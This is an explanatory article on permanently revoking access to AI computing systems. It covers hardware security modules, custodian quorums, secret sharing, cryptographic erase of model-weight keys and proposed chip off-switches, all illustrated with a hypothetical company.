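# Hardware-Enforced Irreversible Revocation of Access to AI Computing Systems

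## What does it mean to take away access to AI computing for good?

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission that a person, program or machine already holds. Most revocation in computing is easy to reverse. For example, an administrator who disables an account on Friday can enable it again on Monday. Irreversible revocation is permanent for the same key, data or device, and nobody can undo it, including the system's owner and administrators. It works by destroying something the permission depended on, either a cryptographic key or a physical feature of a chip.

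A company that trains AI models might want to revoke access permanently so that a thief who steals its model can't read it. A government might want to do so to make smuggled chips stop working. The methods differ greatly in how developed they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed hardware controls by readiness. Cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts, while off-switches inside AI chips are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Key destruction is much more mature, at least for storage. Many manufacturers sell drives that encrypt everything written to them, and an owner can wipe such a drive by erasing its key.

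### Keys, signatures and permissions

A cryptographic key is a number that controls a mathematical operation on data. Only someone who knows the key can perform, reverse or check the operation. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against a burglar who knows the combination.

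Encryption uses a key to turn readable data into ciphertext, which looks like random noise. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Without the key, an attacker has to find a flaw in the method or guess the key, and a 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros.

A digital signature uses two related keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the message came from the owner and that nobody has altered it. The public key does not reveal the private one, so a chip can check signed instructions without storing any secret that an attacker could use to forge them.

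Authentication establishes who someone is. Authorisation, which normally follows, is permission to do something. NIST compares this to a locked room, where a guard examines a visitor's credentials, confirms that the visitor may enter, and only then hands over a key. The difference matters for revocation because a dismissed employee can still prove who she is, even though she has lost, or should have lost, her authorisation. Many systems blur this distinction by authenticating a role instead of a person, so everyone who knows the administrator's password gets all the administrator's privileges. Removing one person from a shared role then means changing the password for everyone else.

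### The parts of an AI computing system

The arithmetic of AI models runs on accelerators, chips such as data-centre GPUs that perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers typically train a model on more than 100,000 of them. Host computers, fairly ordinary servers, feed data to the accelerators and start and stop jobs.

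Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which are stored in a very large file. Anyone who can read that file and has suitable chips can run the model. The big AI companies normally don't give the file to customers. As Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep the weights on servers in the United States and give users abroad access only to the model's capabilities.

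The last category is accounts, which can belong to engineers, administrators, customers or programs. NIST's draft allows a device or a running process to own a key, provided that a human sponsor remains responsible for it. AI agents complicate revocation because they can pass part of their authority to sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the contracts under which agents would operate, would make withdrawing an agent's authority also invalidate every credential derived from it. Without such a rule, an administrator could close an agent's account while its sub-agents kept running.

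A hypothetical company owns a cluster of 10,000 accelerators and one set of model weights, which it stores only in encrypted form. A wrapping key, which is used only to encrypt other keys, protects the key to the weights. The wrapping key is stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without releasing them. Seven employees act as key custodians, and a fixed number of them, called a quorum, must approve any sensitive operation before the module carries it out. The company dismisses one custodian, and thieves later steal some of the accelerators.

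Designers of chip-level controls have large-scale theft or diversion in mind. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which is a modest cluster by frontier standards. Diversion of AI chips does appear to happen. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a customer of the chip designer Nvidia, with smuggling, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

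### Three things that someone can revoke

"Cutting off access" can mean revoking a person's authority, stopping a machine from running, or making data unreadable. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

When the company deletes the dismissed custodian's credentials from the security module, she can no longer approve anything. The accelerators keep running and the weights still decrypt as before, because the other six custodians and the wrapping key are still in place. Something similar happened on a much larger scale on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own employees, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The order restricted who could use the models but left the weights intact.

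The thieves never had accounts to close, so the company needs the stolen accelerators themselves to stop working. In Petrie's design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each keep a usage allowance. Every authorised operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the circuit halts the piece of essential logic that it controls. Only a licence, a signed message meant for that particular chip, raises the allowance again. The count also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that thieves unplugged to carry away needs a new licence before it can run. None of this affects the accelerators still in the building, the custodians' authority or the weights. A person with a readable copy of the weights could still run them on other chips.

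Suppose instead that the company destroys every copy of the wrapping key and any unwrapped copy of the key it encrypts. The weights are still on the disk, but nobody can read them. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, call this technique cryptographic erase and note that it typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. A data centre that encrypts each customer's files under a separate key can also erase one customer's data and leave the others' intact on the same drive. After the erasure, the company's accelerators can still run other models, and its staff can still log in.

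An owner therefore has to know which loss it is trying to prevent. Destroying the wrapping key after the theft would protect the weights but would not stop thieves who only wanted computing power for their own model.

### Four grades of permanence

How long a revocation lasts depends on what has changed and on who retains the means to change it back.

| Grade | What changes | Who could still undo it |
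|---|---|---|
| Account setting | An entry in a list of permissions | Any administrator with rights over the list |
| Expiring permission | A licence runs out | The authoriser, by signing a new licence |
| Destroyed key | The owner erases every copy of a key | Anyone who kept a copy; otherwise nobody |
| Altered silicon | A fuse in the chip changes state | Nobody, by any command to that chip |

An account setting is the weakest grade of revocation, which is often an advantage. NIST's draft includes a "suspended" state for keys whose owner is on leave or that may have been compromised. If the investigation finds nothing wrong, the key goes back into service. The order against Anthropic also belongs in this grade, despite its political weight. Washington lifted it after less than three weeks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it, so his department kept the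 power to switch access off and on throughout.

The word "revocation" can mislead, because NIST uses "key revocation" to mean only a notice to the affected parties to stop using a key. The key still exists, and a person who ignores the notice can keep decrypting with it.

When a permission expires, access ends unless somebody acts to continue it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building rules into AI hardware, observes that an owner controls what information reaches a device and could block a "stop" message. Blocking messages does not help an owner whose chip needs a fresh licence to keep going. The power to undo the revocation therefore moves from the chip's owner to the authoriser, the party or parties holding the private key that signs licences. Revocation is delayed, however, because a chip that stays powered can use up whatever allowance it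 has left, and Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate work. Some designs slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance.

Such a permission can be renewed only while the authoriser's private signing key exists. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, no one could issue a valid licence again, and every chip that needed one would stay off. Petrie treats this as an attack and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

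Once a key is destroyed, the revocation can be undone only by finding a copy of the key or breaking the encryption. NIST's draft requires every copy to be destroyed, including backups, archives, paper printouts, and copies on the devices that carry keys between machines. Chandramouli and Hibbard likewise warn that a key in backup or escrow (held by someone else) could later be used to recover the data. In the example, the company may sincerely believe that the wrapping key is gone when an old backup still exists. Anyone who has that backup, the encrypted files, and the means to use the key can read the weights. It is hard for the owner to prove that no copy survives.

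A forgotten backup can't restore access that was revoked by physically altering a chip. A fuse is a one-time programmable bit in a chip, and setting it makes a lasting physical change that no password or signature can reverse. Chip makers already use fuses for other purposes. Nvidia, for example, fuses keys into its H100 during manufacture. Using fuses to disable an AI accelerator permanently is still a proposal. Ansari describes one version in which sensors trigger the fuses when they detect someone breaking into the chip's enclosure. Restoring the chip would require physically reworking or bypassing its circuits, which would be no easier for the company's own administrators than for thieves.

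The two stronger grades apply to keys and chips but fit people badly. If the company destroys the key on the dismissed custodian's smart card, that key will never work again, but the company can still rehire her next year and issue a new card. Likewise, the owner of a dead accelerator can buy another, and a company that has lost its weights can train a new model if it has the money and the data. The definition of irreversible revocation therefore specifies the same key, data or device, and does not rule out a person or company regaining the capability.

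### What has already left

Revocation at any grade stops future use but does not recall what someone has already copied. If the custodian saved a decrypted copy of the weights to a portable drive before her dismissal, her copy would still run on chips rented elsewhere, even if the company deleted her account, destroyed the wrapping key and burned a fuse in all 10,000 accelerators. Revocation also does not recall answers the model has already given or erase any data left unencrypted. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase where sensitive data reached a drive before anyone turned encryption on, because that data stays readable after the key is destroyed.

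The theft of the accelerators is easier to contain than the theft of the weights. O'Gara and colleagues contrast data and algorithms, which people can duplicate and send around the world, with hardware, which is physical and which an owner can keep from others. If thieves steal 500 accelerators and every chip stops working, they lose all the computing power they stole, whereas thieves who copy the weights can keep making more copies that the company has no way of counting.

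## How does a hardware security module decide who may use a key?

At the example company, the wrapping key stays inside the hardware security module. When a server needs to load the model, a program on it sends the module the encrypted weights key to decrypt. Before decrypting it, the module checks who the caller is, what the caller is allowed to do, and what the wrapping key may be used for.

### One request from start to finish

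The program first has to authenticate. It might send a password or prove that it holds a private key by signing a random number that the module generates. The number is new each time, so an eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded signature.

The module then looks up the caller's role. Thales' *User Access Control*, a manual for the widely sold Luna line of modules, distinguishes a "crypto user", who may only use keys, from a "crypto officer", who may also create and change them. Each key also has its own policy, stored with it as a set of flags. For example, the wrapping key's flags might allow it to decrypt other keys but not to sign anything. If a key is flagged as non-exportable, the module will not output it to any caller. Under PKCS#11, the common programming standard for these devices, a user can change a key from exportable to non-exportable but cannot change it back.

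A non-exportable key can still have copies. Luna's crypto officers manage backup and restore, so a second module may hold the same wrapping key.

If both checks pass, the module does the arithmetic inside its own casing and sends back the result without releasing the key. A Luna module stores its users' keys in encrypted form and decrypts each one into working memory only while using it, according to Thales' *HSM Zeroization*. That memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

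In this case, though, the result is itself a key. Sending a huge file of weights across the network to a central module would be slow, so the module decrypts only the short weights key, which the server then uses to decrypt the file. The wrapping key is as safe as before, but the server now has the weights key in its memory, and the company cannot take it back by changing anything at the module.

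Last, the module logs the request. Microsoft advises customers of its Managed HSM cloud service to capture every authenticated request and key operation. A log is of little use if the people it records can erase it. On Luna modules, a separate auditor manages the log, and Thales specifies that no other user can clear it, not even the module's most senior officer. In October 2026, *Azure Cloud HSM Hardware Audit Logging* (Chawro, 2026) announced a feature that gives customers of another Microsoft service extra evidence of what administrators have done.

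### Roles and logins

Thales divides each Luna module into an administrative part and a partition, which works like a separate virtual module with its own users. Thales splits authority as follows.

| Role | Powers |
|---|---|
| HSM security officer | Sets up the module, updates its firmware, creates and deletes the partition |
| Partition security officer | Sets the partition's policies and sets up the crypto officer |
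| Crypto officer | Creates, changes and uses keys, runs backups, sets up the crypto user |
| Crypto user | Uses keys |
| Auditor | Manages the log |

The HSM security officer cannot use any key in the partition but can delete the partition and all its keys. The officer may therefore be able to make the weights unreadable without being able to read them.

People log in to these roles with a password, a physical token or a smart card. Passwords are the worst for revocation because a dismissed employee still remembers hers and may have shared it. Thales also offers tokens that plug into a separate keypad and are coloured by role: blue for security officers, white for auditors, black for crypto officers and grey for crypto users. An employer can collect a token when someone leaves, but has to be confident that nobody duplicated it. A smart card can hold a private key that never leaves the card.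 If each custodian has her own card, the module can identify her individually, and the employer can delete her entry without affecting the others.

A Luna module zeroises itself after too many failed logins as HSM security officer, destroying the key that encrypts all the others.

### Quorums

Some operations are too risky for one person to approve, such as changing the wrapping key's policy or restoring it from a backup. The company sets a quorum of five out of seven custodians. When a custodian proposes an operation, the module produces a description of it that includes a new random number. Each custodian who agrees signs that description with her card. The module carries out the operation once it has valid signatures from five different custodians. Each signature has to cover the exact request, because otherwise someone could collect approvals for a routine backup and use them for a different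 operation.

Suppose each custodian is corrupt with probability 0.05, independently of the others. There are 21 ways to choose five custodians from seven, so the chance that exactly five are corrupt is 21 × 0.05<sup>5</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 5.92 in a million. Adding the chances of six and seven brings the chance that at least five are corrupt to about 6 in a million.

A quorum can also fail because too few people turn up. If each custodian is absent with probability 0.05, the company can't act when three or more are away, which happens in about 0.38% of attempts, or one in 266. Changing the threshold reduces one risk but increases the other.

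| Approvals needed out of 7 | Chance that enough custodians are corrupt | Chance that too few are present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 0.38% | 6 in a million |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 5 | 6 in a million | 0.38% |
| 7 | Less than 1 in a billion | 30% |

These numbers are optimistic because real custodians are not independent. They have the same employer and perhaps the same manager, they probably use the same model of laptop, and one storm can keep several at home. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a single event that compromises all seven, such as malware that alters what their screens show before they sign. The chance that at least five are compromised then rises from 6 to about 1,006 in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared event, and adding more custodians with the same laptops would not make that event less likely.

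### Splitting the key itself

When a hardware security module requires a quorum of approvals, it holds the complete key at all times, and a rule in its software sets how many custodians must approve the key's use. An attacker who can rewrite that rule, or who finds a bug in it, can use the key without any custodian's approval.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the key into shares instead. A set number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

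Here is a tiny version with three custodians, any two of whom can recover the secret. The secret is 7. All the arithmetic wraps round at 11, much as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 13 becomes 2 and −8 becomes 3. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x. Each custodian receives the height of the line at one point:

- Custodian 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Custodian 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps to 2.
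- Custodian 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which wraps to 5.

If custodians 1 and 2 meet, they subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which wraps to 3, the slope. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. Custodian 1 can't find the secret alone, because her share would also fit a secret of 4 with a slope of 6, or a secret of 9 with a slope of 1. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, and the company chose the slope at random, so she learns nothing about the secret from her share.

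For a real 5-of-7 scheme, the company would replace the line with a curve that takes five points to determine, and would do the arithmetic modulo a prime number larger than any possible key.

Removing a custodian is harder under Shamir's method. When the module counts approvals, the company deletes the custodian's entry and her card becomes useless. Under Shamir's method, she may have kept a copy of her share, and any five old shares can still rebuild the key even after the company issues new ones from a new curve. At least three of the six remaining custodians therefore have to destroy their old shares, so that no more than four are left, assuming nobody made extra copies.

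Anyone who combines the shares on an ordinary computer sees the whole key and can use it from then on without anyone else's approval. Shamir's method therefore suits backups better than daily use, and it is safest to combine the shares inside another security module.

### What the FIPS 140-3 levels test

These rules don't help if a thief can open the module and read the key from its memory. The main US standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) sets out its four levels and the eleven areas it covers, including authentication, physical security, self-tests and key handling. According to NIST, the detailed requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. A laboratory tests the product, and a government validation programme reviews the laboratory's report.

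Each level keeps the requirements of the one below it. *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the certification consultancy Corsec, summarises the four levels. Level 1 requires at least one approved algorithm and production-grade components. Level 2 adds role-based login and physical protection that shows tampering, such as a seal that breaks. Level 3 requires the module to detect and respond to tampering, and to authenticate the individual operator. Under the older FIPS 140-2, for example, the response could be circuitry that erases all unencrypted keys when someone opens the cover, according to DataLocker, a maker of encrypted drives. Level 4 adds protection around the entire module, defences against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and login with more than one kind of credential.

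Level 3 removes the problem of shared roles found at Level 2, because a Level 3 module must identify each person individually. The company can then revoke only the dismissed custodian's access.

A validation applies to particular versions of a product's hardware and firmware. It does not cover the server that receives the weights key, or whether the company picked trustworthy custodians or a sensible quorum.

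### Three ways to control AI computing

A security module can control access to AI computing by releasing a key, signing jobs or signing chip licences.

The company could release the weights key only to machines that pass attestation, a check on a signed statement about a device's identity and software. When a server starts up, its root of trust computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. The root of trust is the small part of a chip whose code and keys every later security check relies on. The security module, or a checking service in front of it, then sends the server a random number. The server replies with the fingerprints, the same random number and a new public key, all signed with a private key that belongs to its chip. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If everything matches, the module encrypts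 the weights key under the server's new public key, so that no other machine can read it.

A thief who copied the encrypted weights to his own computer would fail the attestation check. However, attestation identifies the software that started and can't guarantee that it has no bugs. An attacker who breaks into an approved server after the check can take the key from its memory.

With signed jobs, the weights key matters less. An engineer might ask to run training code on 2,000 accelerators for six hours. Once the custodians approve, the module signs a message containing a fingerprint of the code, the number of chips and an expiry time. The host computers start only jobs with a valid signature. Because the host checks the signature, an administrator who can replace the host's software can remove the check.

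Chip licences would move the check into the accelerator. In Petrie's off-switch design, each chip verifies the authoriser's signature before it adds to its own usage allowance. A security module would hold the authoriser's private key and sign a licence only when a quorum agreed. Security modules already sign messages routinely, but the chips that would enforce the licences exist only as designs.

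Signatures fit revocation better than released keys do. A server that has the weights key can decrypt any copy of the weights until someone clears its memory, and a compromised server can pass the key on. A signature covers one job or one allowance, so the server must send the module another request for the next job or allowance.

### A security module in every new Azure server

Cloud customers already face a choice between keeping keys in a module and releasing them, according to *Microsoft Azure Introduces Azure Integrated HSM* (simranparkhe, 2025). A program can send every request across the network to a central module, which takes time. If the key's policy permits, the program can instead have the key released into its own environment, where protection may fall below FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

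In 2024, Microsoft announced the Azure Integrated HSM, a security module chip of its own design. By April 2026, it was describing the chip as part of every new Azure server. Programs send data to the chip and get results back, but the keys never enter the server's main memory. *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, the chip's published source code, gives each workload a separate partition enforced by hardware. Microsoft has also released an independent audit report.

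For the example company, this could remove one weak point in the request described earlier. The chip supports the common methods of bulk encryption, so in principle it could hold the weights key and decrypt the file piece by piece, without ever sending the key to the server. The server would still have readable weights in memory, because it can't run the model otherwise.

The chip is in far more servers than customers can currently use it on. Microsoft offers it on certain general-purpose and memory-heavy virtual machines that run Windows and have at least eight processor cores but no AI accelerators, and customers have to opt in. The firmware is meant to support confidential virtual machines, which shield their memory from the cloud operator, but the service does not yet offer the chip on them. The chip only caches keys, and the cached copies do not survive a restart of the virtual machine.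 The permanent copies stay in a central service. A company that deletes a key centrally should therefore also restart any virtual machine that may have it cached.

It is also unclear whether the chip is certified. Microsoft describes it as "engineered to meet" Level 3, which doesn't mean it has passed. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page that tracks NIST's queue, shows a "Microsoft HSM Cryptographic Module", apparently this one, still awaiting review in mid-June 2026. By November 30 the module was not among the 172 entries on NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026). That list omits nine other entries, so the module may be one of those, or it may have left the queue. The firmware of Microsoft's central Managed HSM service, by contrast, already has Level 3 validation, according to *Azure Managed HSM and Azure Key Vault Premium are now FIPS 140-3* (chenkaren, 2025).

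### Dismissing the custodian, and bringing her back

An officer revokes the dismissed custodian's authority by deleting her entry from the security module and canceling any approvals she has signed for pending operations. The next time her card signs a request, the module finds no matching public key and rejects the signature.

The company should replace her quickly, because with six custodians and a quorum of five, two absences are enough to block a decision. If each custodian is absent with probability 0.05, decisions are blocked 3.3% of the time, nearly nine times as often as with seven custodians.

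Reversing the revocation is just as easy. On a Luna module, the crypto officer can reset the crypto user's credential, and the partition security officer can reset the crypto officer's if the module's policy allows it. Alibaba Cloud lets crypto officers on its modules create users as well as create and delete keys. An officer with such powers could delete the custodian and later create her again. Because the wrapping key hasn't changed, she would regain the same authority. The company could prevent one friendly administrator from restoring her by requiring a quorum for changes to the list of custodians, but any five custodians could still restore her.

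Even a deleted key may be recoverable at first. Microsoft's Managed HSM keeps deleted keys for a period the customer sets, between 7 and 90 days. If the company stored its wrapping key there, an administrator who deleted it could still recover it during that period.

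## How does destroying a key end access permanently?

After a key is deleted and any recovery period has ended, the files that depended on it can't be read without another copy of the key. *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (2023) traces the idea to the cryptographers Boneh and Lipton, who proposed encrypting data before saving it to disk and discarding the key when the data had to be deleted. The paper also points out that the owner still has to erase a short key instead of a large amount of data, and that a key stored on a hard disk is hard to erase beyond recovery.

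### Two terabytes and 32 bytes

Suppose the example company's weights fill 2 terabytes, which is what a trillion numbers take up at two bytes each. The company protects them in layers:

1. A server generates a random 256-bit weights key and encrypts the file with it.
2. The security module encrypts the weights key under the wrapping key.
3. The server saves the encrypted weights key next to the encrypted file, then erases the readable versions of both.

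The wrapping key is also 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, and only the module has it. To end access, the custodians order the module to erase those 32 bytes. The disks are unchanged and still hold the encrypted weights key, but nobody can decrypt that key, so nobody can decrypt the file.

The company could overwrite the file instead. At a gigabyte per second, that would take about 33 minutes for each copy, and the company would have to find every copy first. Overwriting can also miss data. In the July 2025 draft of their guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive that may put user data anywhere in its 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, although the user can reach only 900. People who rent cloud storage can't reach the physical drives at all, so cryptographic erase may be their only viable option, according to the draft. Destroying the wrapping key also cuts off access to encrypted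 copies that the company has forgotten.

If one wrapping key protects the keys to five models, destroying it makes all five unreadable. To make only one model unreadable, the company would have to find and delete every copy of that model's encrypted weights key, which it stores with every copy of the file. It's much easier to give each model its own wrapping key from the start.

### Why guessing fails

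Someone who has the encrypted file but no key could try every possible key. There are 2<sup>256</sup> of them, or about 1.16 × 10<sup>77</sup>. At 10<sup>18</sup> guesses a second, trying them all would take

1.16 × 10<sup>77</sup> ÷ 10<sup>18</sup> = 1.16 × 10<sup>59</sup> seconds, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>51</sup> years.

The universe is about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old. An attacker would on average find the key halfway through the search, which only halves the time. Hardware a million times faster would still need more than 10<sup>45</sup> years.

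This calculation assumes that guessing the key is the easiest attack. According to the draft, the effort an attack needs depends on the weaker of the key and the encryption method. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, reports that the final guidelines call for at least 128 bits of strength. Even at that minimum, trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys at the same guessing speed would take about 11 trillion years.

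A long key can still be weak if the company didn't choose it randomly. If a faulty random number generator could produce only 2<sup>40</sup> different keys, the same attacker could try them all in about a microsecond, even though each key was 256 bits long. The draft therefore tells owners to check how a device generates its keys. It also rules out the simplest way of encrypting a long file, electronic codebook mode, in which identical blocks of data produce identical blocks of ciphertext and so reveal patterns. The encryption that wraps the weights key has to be as strong as the file's encryption, because an attacker can target the wrapped key instead of the file.

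One key should also encrypt only a limited amount of data. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 change to the standard for XTS-AES, the method that most self-encrypting drives use. The standard now recommends at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and forbids more than 256 tebibytes. The company's 2-terabyte file exceeds the recommended amount, so the company might split it between two weights keys. The same wrapping key can encrypt both keys, and destroying the wrapping key would still make the whole file unreadable.

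### What the NIST guidelines require

NIST published the final version of the guidelines on September 26, 2025, replacing a version from 2014. Private companies can follow them voluntarily, but the draft says US federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140.

The July draft recommends considering cryptographic erase when:

- the owner encrypted all the data before storing it, including any virtual copies;
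- the owner knows where the device stores the key and can properly erase that location;
- the owner erases every copy of the key;
- the owner can also erase any wrapping keys that protect it;
- the owner can identify and use the device's commands for the operation.

The draft's warning about data that reached a drive before encryption also applies when the owner doesn't know whether any did.

The final version covers more types of key, cites the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 for how to zeroise them, and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. The last change matters for the example company because its wrapping key is in a security module, not in the drives that store the weights. According to BitRaser, the final version keeps the draft's warning about backed-up and escrowed keys and includes a request that organisations record the device, the encryption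 settings, the handling of keys and any errors.

### The backup problem

A company that expects to use its model for years has good reason to back up the wrapping key. IBM's *Recovering secure key encrypted volumes* warns that if the master key is lost, data encrypted with a key that depends on it can't be recovered. IBM advises keeping the master key somewhere very safe outside the security module. Such a backup is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it means that erasing the module's copy later doesn't end access.

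Suppose each copy of the key has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. With one copy, the company has a 2% chance of accidentally losing its own weights that year. With three copies that fail independently, the chance falls to 8 in a million. But if the company later wants to destroy the key and has a 99% chance of erasing each copy, the chance of erasing all three is only about 97%.

A backup split into seven Shamir shares, any five of which can rebuild the key, is easier to destroy because the company only has to erase three. With the same 99% chance of erasing each share, the chance that five or more survive is about 2 in a billion. This assumes that nobody has already rebuilt the key or copied a share, and that failures are independent. Five custodians who agreed to keep their shares could still rebuild the key.

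Luna modules offer another way to limit copies. Each module or partition belongs to a cloning domain, identified by a secret, and keys can move only between devices in the same domain. Thales' *Lost PED Keys or PED PINs, or passwords* explains that an owner who loses every copy of the secret can still use the existing keys but can't clone, back up or restore them. Thales describes accidental loss, but a company could deliberately destroy every copy of the secret before destroying a key. Old backups would then be much harder to use, although another module already in the same domain could still receive the keys.

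To end access permanently, a company has to destroy every wrapping key that has ever protected the weights key, including old ones that are easy to overlook. Many companies replace their keys from time to time, which here means decrypting the weights key and encrypting it again under a new wrapping key. If an old disk image still contains the earlier encrypted version, anyone with both that image and the earlier wrapping key can recover the weights key.

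### Copies already in use

A server that has already loaded the model will keep running it after the wrapping key is destroyed, so the company also has to shut down every machine running the model and clear its memory.

Copies of a model's weights might be on many machines, all of which would have to be found. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that companies usually train models on purpose-built clusters but run them on rented accelerators, in shared data centres and across several regions, using the same set of weights for millions of requests. A thief would need a readable copy from only one of those machines.

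According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), while a model is running, its weights normally sit unencrypted in the host computer's memory and travel unencrypted between chips. The machine's operator can read them, and so can anyone with enough privileges or physical access. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the work inside an isolated part of the processor, which shields data from the rest of the system while the processor uses it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary encryption, which protects data in storage or crossing a network.

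Confidential computing makes it less likely that someone copied the weights before the company destroyed the key. It doesn't erase anything by itself, so a protected server that stays on still has a working model.

Readable copies can also end up on disk. When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to a file to help engineers find the fault, and that file could contain the weights key. Engineers may also have saved a fine-tuned version of the model under a different key, and that version would still be usable after the original wrapping key was destroyed.

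### Two meanings of "zeroised"

If a Luna module's log shows that something has been "zeroised", the module's keys may or may not be gone for good, depending on which key the entry refers to.

The key-encryption key protects all the users' stored keys, and the master tamper key provides a separate layer of encryption. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* lists the events that destroy each key.

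| Event | Key destroyed | What brings the contents back |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong voltage or temperature, or interference with the casing | Master tamper key | A reboot |
| A command that locks the module for transport | Master tamper key | A reboot |
| Three failed logins as HSM security officer | Key-encryption key | A backup |
| A zeroise or factory-reset command, a firmware rollback, or a change to a "destructive" policy | Key-encryption key | A backup |
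| Short-circuiting the decommission pins | Key-encryption key | A backup |

Mistyping a password three times destroys every user's keys, even though tampering with the casing only triggers an event that a reboot can reverse.

Rebooting alone doesn't let a thief return the module to normal, however. Under the default settings in Thales' *Security in Operation*, the HSM security officer must also clear the tamper condition. A customer who wants a harsher response can turn on the "Decommission on Tamper" policy. Thales' *Tamper Events*, which covers an older version, says this policy is off by default. That seems reasonable for most customers, since a broken air conditioner could otherwise cause their keys to be wiped.

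Destroying the key-encryption key turns the stored objects into what Thales calls "random blobs of bits", which the module erases the next time it powers on. An officer can then set up the module again with a new key-encryption key. A few keys, including one that certifies that Thales built the module, survive because the key-encryption key never protected them.

Even this stronger form of zeroisation does not erase backups. According to Thales' *Best Practices*, ten failed logins in a row as partition security officer destroy everything in that partition. The officer can then set the partition up again, and a crypto officer can restore the keys from a backup device. Zeroising the example company's module would end access permanently only if no backup could restore the wrapping key. It would also destroy any other keys in the module, so deleting only the wrapping key is usually better.

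### Proving that the key is gone

The encrypted weights look the same before and after the company destroys the key, so inspecting them doesn't show whether the key is gone. A failed attempt to decrypt something with the module isn't conclusive either, because decryption also fails when the module has locked after a tamper event and needs a reboot. Self-encrypting drives have a similar problem. SNIA, a storage industry association, explained in 2023 that cryptographic erase can disrupt a drive's error correction, so attempts to read the drive fail and nobody can check its contents.

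Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft relies mostly on checking that the erase command finished, looking for errors, and keeping a certificate. The certificate records the device's serial number, the technique, the tool and its version, and the names and signatures of the people who checked the work. It's good evidence that staff followed the procedure, but the people who signed it might not have known that a colleague had kept a backup at home.

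A success message can also be wrong. The draft includes a sample statement from a fictional manufacturer whose drive tries to rewrite the key's storage location if it finds a defect there. Even if the rewrite fails, the drive continues and reports success as long as everything else worked. The draft tells buyers to ask how a drive handles such defects.

Large cloud companies have been reluctant to trust such reports. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), which develops open chip designs, says these companies' default policy is to physically destroy drives before they leave a data centre, because the companies don't generally consider cryptographic erase trustworthy. The alliance's specification for a drive component called L.O.C.K. is meant to change that. A separate block in the drive's controller handles the encryption keys, so the drive's ordinary firmware never has access to them. Each key depends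 on two others, one in rewritable memory and one derived from a secret in fuses, and erasing either makes all the data unreadable. The block then reports whether the erasure happened. Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in their storage products.

Other researchers want the device to prove the deletion mathematically. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) objects that secure deletion usually happens inside a "black box", whose owner has to trust the software completely. It describes schemes in which the owner sends the device enough data to fill its entire memory, and the device returns the result of a calculation on all of that data. A device that had kept even a 32-byte key would not have enough room for the data. The owner needs to know exactly how much memory the device has, because a hidden chip would defeat the test. The proof also covers only that one device.

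Testing a device cannot rule out a copy of the key elsewhere. SNIA's 2023 presentation asked how anyone could prove that all copies of a key were gone, and Chandramouli and colleagues still listed what counts as "proof" of sanitisation as an open question in January 2026. The example company's best option is to start collecting evidence when it creates the key. If the module generated the wrapping key internally, marked it as non-exportable, and logged every backup, the company would have a list of copies to destroy. An auditor could then compare that list with the certificates, which would provide strong evidence if the log was complete.

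### What different keys take with them

The consequences of destroying a key depend on what the key did.

| Key destroyed | What stops | What carries on | What could restore access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A custodian's card key | Her approvals | The weights, the accelerators and the other custodians' approvals | A new card |
| The wrapping key | Decrypting the stored weights | The accelerators, staff logins and any model already loaded | A backup of the key |
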